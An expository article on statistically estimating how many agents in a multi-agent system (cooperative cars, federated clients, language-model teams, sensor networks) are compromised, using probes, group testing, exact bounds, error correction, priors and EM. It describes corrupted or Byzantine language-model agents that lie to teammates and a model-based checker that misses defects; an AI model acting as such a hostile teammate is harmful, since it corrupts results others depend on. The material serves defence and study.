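# Estimating the fraction of compromised agents in a multi-agent system from a small number of probing samples

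## The problem of an unknown number of compromised agents

A multi-agent system is a group of machines or programs that pool information or divide up work. Cars may exchange sensor data, phones may train a model together, and several language models may debate to reach one answer. Pooling usually helps every member, but it also gives an attacker who controls one member a way to reach all the others. Many defences have a setting for the number of members the attacker controls. The people who run these systems rarely know that number, so they must estimate it, often from a handful of quick tests early in operation.

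Suppose six cars are at an intersection. Each carries a lidar (a laser scanner) and runs the same neural network, which turns the scan into a feature map, a compressed grid of numbers describing the surroundings. One car, the ego agent, receives feature maps from the other five, averages them with its own and decodes the average into boxes around nearby objects. In *Among Us*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) found that with five honest teammates the ego car's average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, was 81.3, compared with 63.5 when it used its own sensors alone. When one of the five sent features with small perturbations optimised to cause errors, the score without a defence fell to 39.7, well below what the ego car achieved alone.

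In ROBOSAC, the defence Li and colleagues propose, the ego car draws a few teammates at random, fuses only their features with its own, and compares the resulting boxes with those from its own sensors. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the fused result; if they don't, it draws again. The car has to decide beforehand how many teammates to draw, and the formula for that number depends on the fraction who are hostile. A car that has just reached an unfamiliar junction doesn't know that fraction, so ROBOSAC also includes an estimator that tries progressively smaller groups of teammates.

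Checking credentials doesn't reveal how many agents are compromised either. In *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service*, Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021) point out that an attacker can send properly authenticated data that is still wrong. A valid signature shows which car sent a message but doesn't show whether the message is true.

Let n be the number of agents being judged, f the number of them that are compromised, meaning that an attacker controls their messages, and η = f/n the compromised fraction. In the example, n is five because the ego car is judging the others. A hat, as in f̂ and η̂, marks an estimate or the value someone has entered into a defence. In a group of five, η can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the smallest possible mistake is 20 percentage points.

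The same gap appears in federated learning, where many devices, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data and uploads the result, and the server averages the uploads. A compromised client, called Byzantine, can upload anything. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) assume that the number and identities of the Byzantine clients are unknown to the server, and note that the usual defences still require an estimate of the number.

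Teams of language-model agents are the newest case. In some teams, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, while in others a router passes each question to the model that seems best suited. The models may come from developers who have no reason to trust each other. In *Among Us* (a different paper from the driving one of that name), Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added deliberately corrupted models to teams of honest ones. With five corrupted models in the pool, performance was 88.0% lower on a safety benchmark, 58.9% lower on school mathematics and 51.5% lower on a test of truthfulness than with honest models only. The damage generally grew with the number of corrupted models.

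The number of compromised agents may differ from the number a defence needs to tolerate. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers and discards up to F of those that score below its own. F covers both attackers and honest agents that are unreliable. In the paper's main experiment, a team of seven had one attacker and two weak but honest models, and F was 3, whereas an exact count of attackers would have given 1. In what follows, the count includes only attackers, but honest, error-prone agents still matter because they make the attackers harder to count.

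The theory behind these defences mostly takes the number of compromised agents as given. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticises standard models of Byzantine faults for assuming a fixed, known number of bad agents, because the proportion in a deployed team can change as a compromise spreads from one agent to the next.

### Detecting, identifying, counting

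Someone who suspects an attack may want to know whether it is happening, which agents are behind it, or how many agents are involved. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering them takes different amounts of evidence.

Detecting whether any teammate is hostile takes the least computation. The ego car can fuse all five feature maps once and compare the result with its own view; a large disagreement suggests at least one attacker. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't trust even the ego car's own features and instead compares each frame's detections with those of the previous frame. In the paper's measurements, the similarity between successive frames averaged around 0.8 in normal driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. This kind of alarm distinguishes f = 0 from f ≥ 1, but not one attacker from four.

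Identification labels every agent as honest or compromised. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, keep a running trust score for each car and flag any car whose score drops below a threshold. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-uniGuard*, split the team in two, test both halves, and keep splitting whichever half looks bad until each hostile car is isolated. The number of compromised agents is then found by counting the labels. This count can be right even when some labels are wrong, because missing one attacker and flagging one honest car cancel out.

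Counting means finding f without identifying the compromised agents. Statisticians have solved similar problems for decades with pooled tests. Group testing goes back to 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed mixing soldiers' blood samples and testing the mixture for syphilis, since one negative result clears everyone in the pool. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) describes a branch of the subject that uses such pools only to estimate how many members of a population are infected. Identifying the infected individuals may be unnecessary, intrusive or infeasible, as in studies of insect populations.

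Pooled tests can be used to estimate the number of compromised agents, f, without identifying them. If each agent is independently included in a pool with probability 1/2, the pool contains no compromised agents with probability (1/2)^f. If the tests are reliable and about half of many such pools test clean, there is probably one compromised agent; a quarter suggests two, and an eighth suggests three.

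For large groups and error-free tests, estimating the number of compromised agents takes far fewer tests than identifying them. If the tester can choose each pool based on earlier results, estimating the count to within a fixed percentage takes a number of tests that grows only like log log f, according to Aldridge and colleagues, whereas identifying the compromised agents typically takes on the order of f log(n/f). The two aims also favour different designs. *A comparison of group testing architectures for COVID-19 testing* (2020) recommends testing pools without retesting their members when the aim is to estimate prevalence, whereas Dorfman's scheme retests the members of every positive pool.

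With five teammates, most of the saving from counting the hostile ones instead of identifying them disappears. There are six possible counts and 32 possible sets of hostile teammates. Each probe has two outcomes, so even with perfect probes it takes at least three to distinguish all the counts and at least five to distinguish all the sets. Three probes are not always enough to find the count. To distinguish five hostile teammates from four, the ego car has to test each teammate alone, because any pool of two or more tests as contaminated in both cases. Those five tests also identify the hostile teammates.

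### Probes and their two kinds of error

A probe is one test of one agent or one group of agents, and its outcome is either clean or contaminated. For the ego car, a probe is one fused detection run plus a comparison with the car's own view. In federated learning, the server can do the testing. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), a trusted server uses its own loss function to score each client's update and builds the next model from the best-scoring updates. Chen and colleagues object that such approaches need representative data on the server, which can raise the privacy concerns that federated learning was meant to avoid. In a language-model team, a probe might be a question whose answer the tester already knows, or another model's verdict on an agent's answer.

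All of these methods depend on the quality of the reference they compare against. The ego car uses data from teammates because its own sensors miss things. When an honest teammate reveals a pedestrian behind a parked truck, the fused result differs from the ego car's own view, and a strict enough test will flag that difference as a sign of attack.

A group probe tests several agents' combined output and should come out contaminated if even one of them is compromised. Hu and colleagues formalize this as a noisy test of whether a chosen group contains any malicious agent. The false-alarm rate α is the probability that a probe of only honest agents comes out contaminated, and the miss rate β is the probability that a probe including a compromised agent comes out clean.

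| | Outcome: clean | Outcome: contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Every probed agent is honest | Correct (probability 1 − α) | False alarm (probability α) |
| At least one probed agent is compromised | Miss (probability β) | Correct (probability 1 − β) |

False alarms raise the count of compromised agents and misses lower it. Hu and colleagues require their bounds on α and β to hold for every possible group, and say that a suitable threshold keeps both below 0.05 in practice.

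That condition is hard to meet. Aldridge and colleagues mention that a large amount of negative blood can dilute a positive sample until the test misses it, and something similar could happen when the ego car averages one hostile feature map with many honest ones. The attacker can also influence β, so a miss rate measured on crude attacks can be badly wrong for careful ones. Liu and colleagues study a compromised car that hides or invents a single object while reporting many others correctly. Against one family of invented-object attacks, their method's detection rate was up to 96.4 percentage points higher than ROBOSAC's, so in the worst case ROBOSAC caught fewer than one attacker in twenty.

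### Why the budget is small

More probes would average out many of these errors, but the defender seldom has time to run them. Li and colleagues timed one fused detection run at 27 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Their lidar data arrives every 200 milliseconds, so the probing budget N is 7 per frame.

The protocol of Lee and colleagues needs n(1 + 2T) language-model calls for n agents and T rounds of discussion, because each agent answers once and then, in every round, uses one call to score its neighbours and another to revise its answer. With seven agents and three rounds, a single question takes 49 calls. Scoring accounts for 21 of them, even though each agent scores all its neighbours in one prompt.

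Yu and colleagues say that one of the main difficulties for any defence that samples at random is that the system stays exposed to the attack while compromised agents are slowly identified. Their method settled within about two to four frames, on average, for five cars, but took about 100 frames for fifteen, which is twenty seconds at five frames a second. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of a tracking system that drops a known object after 60 missed detections in a row, which is two seconds at its rate of 30 frames a second. In their own driving simulation, an attacker caused a collision by keeping an oncoming car out of the victim's view during a left turn. These are different systems, so the times aren't exactly comparable, but an estimate that takes twenty seconds could easily arrive after the harm.

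With a small budget, the estimate also depends heavily on chance. Suppose two agents are compromised, the probes make no errors, and the defender forms seven pools, tossing a coin for each agent to decide whether to include it in each pool. Each pool has a one-in-four chance of containing neither compromised agent, so there is about a 13% chance that none of the seven will be clean. The defender then can't use the share of clean pools to estimate f, and can conclude little more than that f is probably not zero.

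### Where the number enters a defence

A common defence in federated learning is the trimmed mean. For each model parameter, it discards the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest of the n reported values and averages the remaining n − 2f̂, where f̂ is the estimated number of compromised agents.

In ROBOSAC it decides how many teammates to trust at once. For a budget of N draws and a desired probability p of at least one draw without attackers, the size of the draw is

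s = ⌊ln[1 − (1 − p)^(1/N)] / ln(1 − η̂)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With N = 7 and p = 0.99, an η̂ of 0.2 gives three teammates, 0.4 gives one, and 0.6 gives none. Among five teammates, then, one more suspected attacker can cut the number of partners from three to one.

Neither rule requires the attackers' identities, so a count alone is useful. An underestimate (f̂ < f) prepares the defence for fewer attackers than it faces, and an overestimate (f̂ > f) prepares it for more. Chen and colleagues group exact estimates and overestimates together as non-underestimation, which makes sense because they prove that an underestimate can leave the combined result arbitrarily wrong.

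## Testing agents one at a time

The most direct way to calculate f̂ is to draw s of the n agents at random, test each one alone and scale up the count. If x of the s agents test as contaminated, the estimate is f̂ = nx/s. For example, one contaminated result among five agents from a team of twenty gives f̂ = 4. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024), a paper on error bounds for this kind of sampling, starts from the same estimate. Factory inspectors judge a crate of parts in the same way, and their mathematics applies here as long as the attacker can't predict which agents the defender will draw. This also assumes, for now, that the test never errs.

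### What a clean sample rules out

When attackers are few, a small sample will often contain none of them. The estimate is then zero, which is far too confident, and the defender needs to know how large f could be without the sample catching anyone. The chance that a sample misses every compromised agent is

C(n − f, s) / C(n, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top counts the samples that contain only honest agents and the bottom counts all possible samples. This is the zero case of the hypergeometric distribution, in which the chance of drawing exactly x compromised agents is C(f, x) · C(n − f, s − x) / C(n, s).

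Many calculations, including ROBOSAC's formula for how many teammates to draw, use (1 − η)^s instead. This treats the draws as independent, as if the tester put each agent back before picking the next. In practice, a tester doesn't draw the same agent twice, so each honest agent drawn slightly raises the share of compromised agents among the rest, and a long run of honest agents is less likely than the approximation implies. With eight compromised agents among twenty, five draws miss them all with probability 0.051, while the approximation gives 0.078. With 800 among 2,000, the two figures for five draws agree to within half a percent.

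To turn a clean sample into an upper limit, the defender discards every value of f that would produce a sample this clean no more than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value is the 95% upper limit. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, trace the idea to Clopper and Pearson, who worked it out for independent draws in 1934, and credit Konijn (1973) and Buonaccorsi (1987) with the version for finite populations. Statisticians call such limits exact because they are calculated from the distribution itself rather than from a bell-curve approximation, which would be useless at these sample sizes.

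If n = 20 and f = 8, the probability that five tests all come out clean is C(12, 5)/C(20, 5) = 792/15,504, or about 0.051. For f = 9 it is 0.030. The upper limit after five clean tests is therefore 8, so the attacker may still control 40% of the team even though a quarter of it has passed. Ten clean tests lower the limit to 3, since the probability is 0.105 for f = 3 and 0.043 for f = 4.

| Clean tests, out of 20 agents | 95% upper limit on f, exact | Same limit if draws were independent |
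|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the approximation still allows two compromised agents even though the defender has tested everyone. This error is on the cautious side, but defences that give up honest partners for each suspected attacker would lose more of them than necessary. The last few possibilities also take many tests to eliminate. The defender must test 19 of the 20 agents to rule out even a single compromised one at the 95% level.

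These one-sided limits suit someone who worries only about f being too high. A conventional two-sided interval splits the 5% between the two ends, so five clean tests give a range of 0 to 9. Bartroff and colleagues choose which values to discard so that the intervals are as short as possible on average over all outcomes. For the team of twenty, their method gives 0 to 8 if all five sampled agents are clean, and 1 to 12 if one is compromised, compared with 1 to 13 for the conventional method. Their method shortens each of these intervals by one agent, and the remaining width comes from having tested only five.

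When the population is large, the number of tests needed hardly depends on its size. A server with ten thousand clients and one with a million both need 14 clean tests to conclude with 95% confidence that η is below 20%, 29 to conclude that it is below 10%, and 59 to conclude that it is below 5%.

At the other extreme, the ego car from the intersection has five teammates and time for seven probes per frame, so it can test all five separately within one frame and have no sampling error. If it stopped after three clean tests, it could rule out only f ≥ 3. For a team that small, test errors matter much more than sampling error.

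### Correcting for a test that errs

If a fraction η of the agents is compromised, the expected rate of contaminated results is

q = η(1 − β) + (1 − η)α = α + η(1 − α − β),

with α the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate. Solving for η gives

η̂ = (q̂ − α) / (1 − α − β),

where q̂ is the observed rate. Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper of 1978, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It only makes sense if α + β is below 1, which means that the test flags compromised agents more often than honest ones.

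*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the correction to skills, the add-on packages that extend what an AI agent can do. An automatic classifier flagged 26.1% of skills as vulnerable. On 200 skills with known labels, it missed 11 of the 63 vulnerable ones (β = 0.175) and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 harmless ones (α = 0.058). The corrected rate is (0.261 − 0.058)/(1 − 0.058 − 0.175), or 26.5%. It is close to the observed rate only because the two kinds of error happened to nearly cancel. If the same classifier had flagged 10% of skills, the corrected rate would be 5.5%.

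The correction behaves much worse with five agents. Suppose the test has α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and the team again has twenty members. One contaminated result out of five gives η̂ = (0.2 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.143, or about 2.9 compromised agents. Two give 8.6, three give 14.3 and four give all twenty. Zero contaminated results give −2.9, and five give 25.7. Each additional contaminated result raises the estimate by 5.7 agents, compared with 4 for an error-free test, because the correction divides by 0.7. This division magnifies random fluctuations along with the signal.

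*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate falls below zero whenever the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, and five agents will quite often produce fewer false alarms than average. The usual remedy is to report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of review comments make the same point, reports zero for any observed rate under 3.2%. Reporting zero keeps the estimate within range but adds no evidence that f is zero.

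*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the output of agents handling customer transactions. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When q̂ = 0, the numerator can't be positive for any α and β, so the corrected estimate is zero or less. By the paper's figures, the checker caught only about a fifth of defect patterns, and a test that weak can leave the formula with no detections to scale up.

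Exact upper limits handle test errors better, because the defender can include the miss rate when calculating the probability of a clean sample. In the earlier example of twenty agents and five clean results, if the test never raises false alarms but misses 20% of compromised agents, the upper limit rises from 8 to 10. If it misses half, the limit rises to 17, so the five tests rule out almost nothing. ROBOSAC caught the invented-object attacks less than one time in twenty. At that miss rate, five clean results would be at least 77% likely even if every agent were hostile.

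α and β are themselves estimates, which adds further uncertainty. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) analyzes an antibody survey with 50 positive results. The crude rate was 1.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.11% to 1.97%. Researchers had estimated the test's miss rate from 157 known positive samples and its false-alarm rate from 371 known negative ones, three of which tested positive. Accounting for both error rates and their uncertainty gave an interval from 0.20% to 3.50%, nearly four times as wide. Most surveys of this kind have thousands of subjects. A defender with five agents starts with a far wider interval, and the uncertainty in α and β widens it further.

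Simulation can carry the uncertainty in the error rates into the final estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* redraws the error rates 10,000 times from the distributions that its calibration set implies, resamples the data each time, applies the correction and takes the middle 95% of the results. The method assumes that the error rates are the same across all the pairs, as the paper acknowledges. That may be reasonable for review comments, which aren't written to avoid the classifier. But an attacker tries to avoid detection, and resampling can't measure how much this has raised β.

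### New agents or repeated tests

A defender with tests to spare can test new agents or retest those already in the sample. Testing new agents reduces the sampling error, which comes from having seen only part of the team. Retesting reduces the test error for agents already in the sample but leaves the sampling error unchanged.

The table uses the formulas above to make the comparison for twenty agents, five of them compromised. The test has α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, and its errors are independent from one test to the next. The spread is the standard deviation of f̂ after the Rogan–Gladen correction, measured in agents.

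| Plan | Tests used | Spread of f̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents, once each | 5 | 5.4 |
| The same five, three times each, majority verdict | 15 | 4.1 |
| Fifteen different agents, once each | 15 | 2.7 |
| All twenty agents, once each | 20 | 2.1 |
| Five agents, repeated without limit | unlimited | 3.4 |

Testing fifteen different agents once each gives a better estimate of the number compromised than testing five agents any number of times. A defender estimating that number should therefore generally test every agent once before retesting any. To identify a particular agent as compromised and expel it, however, the defender wants more than one result against it.

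Repeats help only to the extent that their errors are independent, and often they aren't. If the test flags an honest car for seeing more than the ego car does, it will usually flag that car again in the next frame. Similarly, a lie that falls below the threshold once will probably do so again while the scene stays the same. Three matching results may then provide little more evidence than one. Spacing out the repeats or changing the question between them makes the errors more independent, but takes time that the defender may not have.

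### Starting from a prior

Defenders usually know something before they test anyone. They may know that attacks are rare on this network, or that all the agents run the same software and would fall together. Bayes' rule combines such knowledge with the test results. The defender gives each value of f a prior probability, multiplies it by the chance of the observed results at that value, and rescales the products so that they sum to one. For s clean results from an error-free test,

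P(f | clean) ∝ P(f) · C(n − f, s) / C(n, s).

The answer is a full distribution over f that excludes negative values, but with five tests the prior largely determines it. The next table applies four priors to the same evidence, five clean tests in a team of twenty.

| Prior belief | Expected f before testing | Expected f after five clean tests | 95% upper limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 20 equally likely | 10 | 2.1 | 7 |
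| Each agent compromised independently, 5% chance | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Each agent compromised independently, 40% chance | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 80% chance of no attack, otherwise 1 to 20 equally likely | 2.1 | 0.09 | 0 |

Four defenders with different priors who saw identical results would put the upper limit at 7, 2, 9 and 0. The independent priors seem harmless but are very strong, because they fix the expected fraction of hostile agents among the untested ones before any testing is done. If an attacker compromises each agent by a separate coin toss with a known bias, the five clean agents carry no information about the other fifteen. The expected count falls only because the five clean agents no longer contribute to it.

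The last prior, by contrast, treats compromise as all or nothing for the whole team, so finding a few clean agents is good evidence that nobody has attacked. That may be reasonable if the agents share one vulnerability that an attacker would exploit everywhere. It would be reckless against an attacker who prefers to control only two agents, because the prior gives that case a weight of only 1%.

In sensor networks, *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) derives the best rule for combining reports under two kinds of prior knowledge about where the Byzantine nodes are. In simulations, this rule did better than earlier ones. However, the paper takes the prior as given, and a team meeting for the first time has no record from which to estimate one. It is therefore sensible to run the calculation under several priors and check whether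 the decision changes, as it often will at s = 5.

### Estimating when nobody knows the right answer

Everything so far assumes that the defender can mark a result as clean or contaminated, which requires some kind of reference. Without one, the defender can still record what all the agents report over the first few rounds and check which agents agree with each other. Honest agents tend to agree because they observe the same world, so a bloc that keeps contradicting the rest stands out.

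Dawid and Skene published the standard model for this in the late 1970s. It is now used mainly in crowdsourcing, where many paid workers label the same images or texts and some are careless. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that the problem closely resembles that of a sensor network reporting to a central computer. In the model, each question has a true answer that nobody sees, and each worker has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the worker is to give each response when each answer is true. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the two assumptions that make the model workable, which are that workers behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed.

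For yes-or-no questions, each worker's matrix depends on only two numbers, the chance of saying yes when the truth is yes and the chance of saying yes when it is no. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls this the two-coin model and also describes a one-coin model, in which a single number determines both. Under the two-coin model, five agents have ten unknown rates, which is a lot to estimate from a few rounds. A two-type model assumes that all honest agents share one pair of rates and all compromised agents share another, which leaves only four rates and the share η to estimate, however large the team is.

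Expectation–maximisation, or EM, is the usual way to fit such a model. It starts from a guess at the five numbers and alternates between two steps:

1. For each agent, compute the probability that it is compromised, given its record and the current guess.
2. Re-estimate the rates, with each agent counting towards both types in proportion to that probability, and set η̂ to the average of the probabilities.

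The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose the current guess is that honest agents are wrong 10% of the time, compromised agents are wrong 80% of the time, and η̂ = 0.4. An agent that was wrong in two of four rounds is then compromised with probability 0.68, compared with 0.06 for one wrong answer and 0.99 for three. Adding these probabilities over the whole team gives f̂, so the method can produce a count without classifying the doubtful agents as honest or compromised.

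EM can converge to a poor solution, for example when its starting values are bad. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves how fast a modified version of EM converges to the true labels and shows that it also estimates the workers' abilities accurately. The paper also compares this approach with majority voting and finds both advantages and pitfalls.

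### The precedent in spectrum sensing

Radio engineers faced the problem of unknown attackers well before designers of language-model teams did. A cognitive radio is an unlicensed device that may use a licensed channel when the licensed user isn't transmitting. Because a single radio can easily miss a faint signal, several radios check the channel and each sends a yes-or-no report to a fusion centre, which combines the reports. *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2015) describes two motives for sending false reports. A compromised radio may report a busy channel as idle, so that others transmit and cause interference, or an idle channel as busy, so that it can use the channel alone. The licensed system doesn't exchange signals with the unlicensed one, so the fusion centre generally has no outside source to check the reports against.

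*Adaptive Learning of Byzantines' Behavior in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (Vempaty, Agrawal and colleagues, 2011) describes a fusion centre that learns from the radios' reports over time. It identifies the Byzantine radios, estimates how often they raise false alarms and how often they report real signals, and uses those estimates to redesign its rule for combining reports. The errors in the estimated rates shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. This rate is normal for statistical estimates, but it is slow for a defender who wants an answer after five rounds.

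The closest precedent for estimating the compromised fraction itself is *Decentralized Hypothesis Testing in Wireless Sensor Networks*, by Soltanmohammadi, Orooji and Naraghi-Pour. Their model has two types of node, and the fusion centre doesn't know the true states, the nodes' types, the error rates or the fraction of nodes of each type. Their procedure runs EM for each candidate sequence of true states and keeps the sequence under which the reports are most probable. Ten rounds allow 1,024 sequences, which was too many for the larger simulations, so in several of these they assumed that the true state changed at most once.

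Soltanmohammadi and colleagues made 40 of 100 nodes Byzantine in their main tests. In the easier setting, honest nodes raised false alarms 10% of the time and detected a real event 90% of the time, while the rates for Byzantine nodes were 90% and 30%. In the harder setting, the rates were 20% and 70% for honest nodes and 90% and 15% for Byzantine nodes. A fairly good sensor that inverted its verdicts would produce those last two rates. They compared EM with a reputation method that takes a majority vote in each round and distrusts any node that often disagrees with the majority. EM needed fewer rounds in both settings. In the easier setting, its errors approached zero as the number of nodes grew, even with only four rounds.

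In the harder setting the reputation method failed completely because it builds reputations from the vote total, which averages 48 whether or not the event is real. When the event is real, the 60 honest nodes cast on average 42 votes for it and the 40 Byzantine nodes cast 6. When there is no event, the honest nodes cast 12 and the Byzantine nodes 36. The total therefore carries almost no information about the truth. EM can still work because it tracks individual nodes, and the ones that vote yes in one state are mostly the ones that vote no in the other. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) puts the critical fraction of Byzantine sensors, at which the centre can only guess, at one half. Against a majority vote, attackers with better sensors than the honest nodes reduce the centre to guessing with 40% of the nodes.

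The error measures in that work cover the nodes' labels, the true states and the error rates, but none directly measures the error in the estimated share, η̂. A low rate of wrong labels still guarantees a good count, because the number of labelled attackers can't be off by more than the number of wrong labels. The result is therefore encouraging for η̂.

A more basic limit applies at any sample size. Soltanmohammadi and colleagues prove that any table of reports is exactly as probable if every true state is reversed and the types exchange roles accordingly. The reports can show that the team contains a bloc of 60 and a bloc of 40, but not which bloc is honest, so f could be 40 or 60. Soltanmohammadi and colleagues resolve this by assuming that honest nodes are the majority. Soltanmohammadi and Naraghi-Pour (2014) make the same assumption in *Fast detection of malicious behavior in cooperative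 spectrum sensing* and show that every algorithm needs it if it has no other prior information about the radios. An estimate made this way can never exceed one half. If attackers are the majority, the method will count the honest agents as the attackers and fit the reports equally well.

Vempaty and colleagues write that their method can identify the Byzantine radios whatever their percentage, which seems to contradict this. But as Soltanmohammadi and colleagues describe it, the earlier method compares each node's transmissions with those expected from honest nodes, so the fusion centre already knows enough to tell which bloc is honest. A few agents that the defender has good reason to trust would serve the same purpose, as would an occasional question with a known answer. The defender can tell the two blocs apart with even one such question if they answer it differently.

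These results may not carry over well to small teams. One hundred nodes over four rounds supply 400 reports from which to estimate five numbers, whereas five teammates supply only 20. Suppose all five are honest and each is wrong 10% of the time. There is about a 24% chance that at least one will be wrong in two or more of the four rounds, and the method in the EM example above would class that agent as more likely compromised than not. One such mistake shifts the estimated compromised share by 20 percentage points in a team of five, while such mistakes barely change it among a hundred agents.

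A related difficulty is that honest but weak agents can be mistaken for compromised ones. Soltanmohammadi and Naraghi-Pour allow for more than two types, so that radios with poor reception needn't share a label with liars, and report that EM converged within five iterations in all their tests. Extra types need more data, though. A few unnecessary types stay empty and do no harm in a network of hundreds of sensors, but they can fit the noise in a team of five. Zhang and colleagues add that such methods cope well with radios that lie independently but are vulnerable to radios that coordinate their lies, because coordination breaks the assumption of independent errors.

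One example with a small team is *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney, 2015), which simulates six nodes, two of them Byzantine, with no fusion centre. Each node judges its neighbours by whether their past signal readings look like one bell curve, as an honest node's should, or a mixture of two, as they would if the node falsified only some of its readings. The method fits the mixture with EM. It avoids the mirror-image problem because each node learns the true states of past rounds through feedback, so it still needs known answers, but only after the fact. The simulated attack was also easy to detect, because a Byzantine node shifted half of its readings by 9 units, while honest readings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.4.

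## Testing ever smaller groups of teammates

An ego car can check its teammates' reports against its own sensors. ROBOSAC, the driving defence described at the start, relies on that check, and it appears to be the first method to estimate a team's compromised fraction directly from a few early tests.

### From fitting lines to choosing teammates

ROBOSAC adapts RANSAC (random sample consensus), an algorithm for fitting a model to data that contain gross errors. *Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) illustrates the need for it with seven points on a graph, six close to a straight line and one far away. A common remedy at the time was to fit a line to all the points, discard whichever point fitted worst, and repeat. Here, the bad point pulls the line towards itself, so the remedy discards three good points and keeps the bad one.

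RANSAC starts from as few points as possible. To fit a line, it picks two points at random, draws the line through them and counts how many of the others lie close to it. It repeats this with new pairs until enough do, then fits a final line to all the points that agree. Sooner or later it picks two good points, and most of the other good points lie near their line.

Suppose a share η of the data is bad and each sample contains s points. If the picks are independent, a sample contains only good points with probability (1 − η)^s, and N samples in a row all contain a bad point with probability [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N. To get at least one clean sample with probability p, the number of samples has to be

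N = ⌈ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − η)^s)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For data that are half bad and samples of four points, Fischler and Bolles calculate that 90% confidence takes about 36 samples.

Li and colleagues sample random groups of s teammates instead of data points. ROBOSAC matches the group's fused boxes to the ego car's own so that they overlap as much as possible, and accepts the group if the remaining difference is at most a threshold ε, which Li and colleagues set to 0.3. If all N draws fail, the ego car uses only its own sensors. For one attacker among five teammates (η = 0.2), groups of three and p = 0.99, the formula gives N = 7. Solving it for s instead of N gives the group-size formula in the first section.

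When the ego car knows η, even a small number of draws helps. In the case just described, one draw per frame found three honest teammates in 45% of frames and gave an average precision of 69.8, compared with 63.5 for the ego car alone. Seven draws per frame found three honest teammates in every frame and raised the average precision to 77.3.

ROBOSAC judges a sample only by whether it agrees with the ego car, whereas RANSAC counts how many of the other data points agree with the sample. A large enough bloc of bad points that agree with each other can therefore mislead RANSAC, while ROBOSAC can work even when most teammates are hostile. ROBOSAC also avoids the mirror-image problem from the previous section, where the reports show two blocs but not which one is honest. However, it depends entirely on the ego car's own view being right.

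### Working down from five teammates to one

Li and colleagues call their estimator aggressive-to-conservative probing because it first assumes that all teammates are honest, then assumes this of fewer and fewer. If a group of s teammates tests clean and the probe hasn't erred, all s are honest, so any compromised teammates are among the other n − s. This gives the bound f ≤ n − s, on which the estimator rests.

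With five teammates, a clean group of three shows that f is at most 2, but f could be lower because one or both of the teammates left out may be honest too. To conclude that f is 2, the ego car also needs evidence that no group of four is clean. It gets this evidence by drawing groups of four at random until it would almost certainly have found a clean one if any existed.

The car uses the formula for N to calculate how many draws that takes. For each possible count f, it sets η = f/n and s = n − f, the size of the largest group that could still be clean, and makes at most N attempts at that size. With p = 0.99, the caps are as follows.

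| Group size | Estimate f̂ if a group this size is clean | Cap on attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 19 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 1 | 4 | 21 |

For the whole team the formula breaks down, since it contains the logarithm of zero, but one attempt is enough because there is only one group of five. The procedure then runs like this:

1. Start with η̂ = 1, so that the car trusts nobody.
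2. Test all five teammates together. If they are clean, set f̂ = 0 and stop.
3. Otherwise test a random group of four, then three, then two, then one, with one probe for each size. End the pass at the first clean group.
4. When a group of s is clean, set f̂ = 5 − s. Stop testing groups of that size or smaller, since they can't improve the bound.
5. Go back to the larger sizes and make further passes over them, until a larger group is clean or the attempts at every remaining size have reached their caps.

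If no group is ever clean, the car keeps making passes over all the sizes until it reaches the caps, and η̂ stays at 1. Li and colleagues call the return to larger groups in the last step "retrospect". Without it, the estimate would depend on which size succeeded first. A random group of three is more likely to be clean than a random group of four, so the car will often find a clean group of three first, even when only one teammate is hostile.

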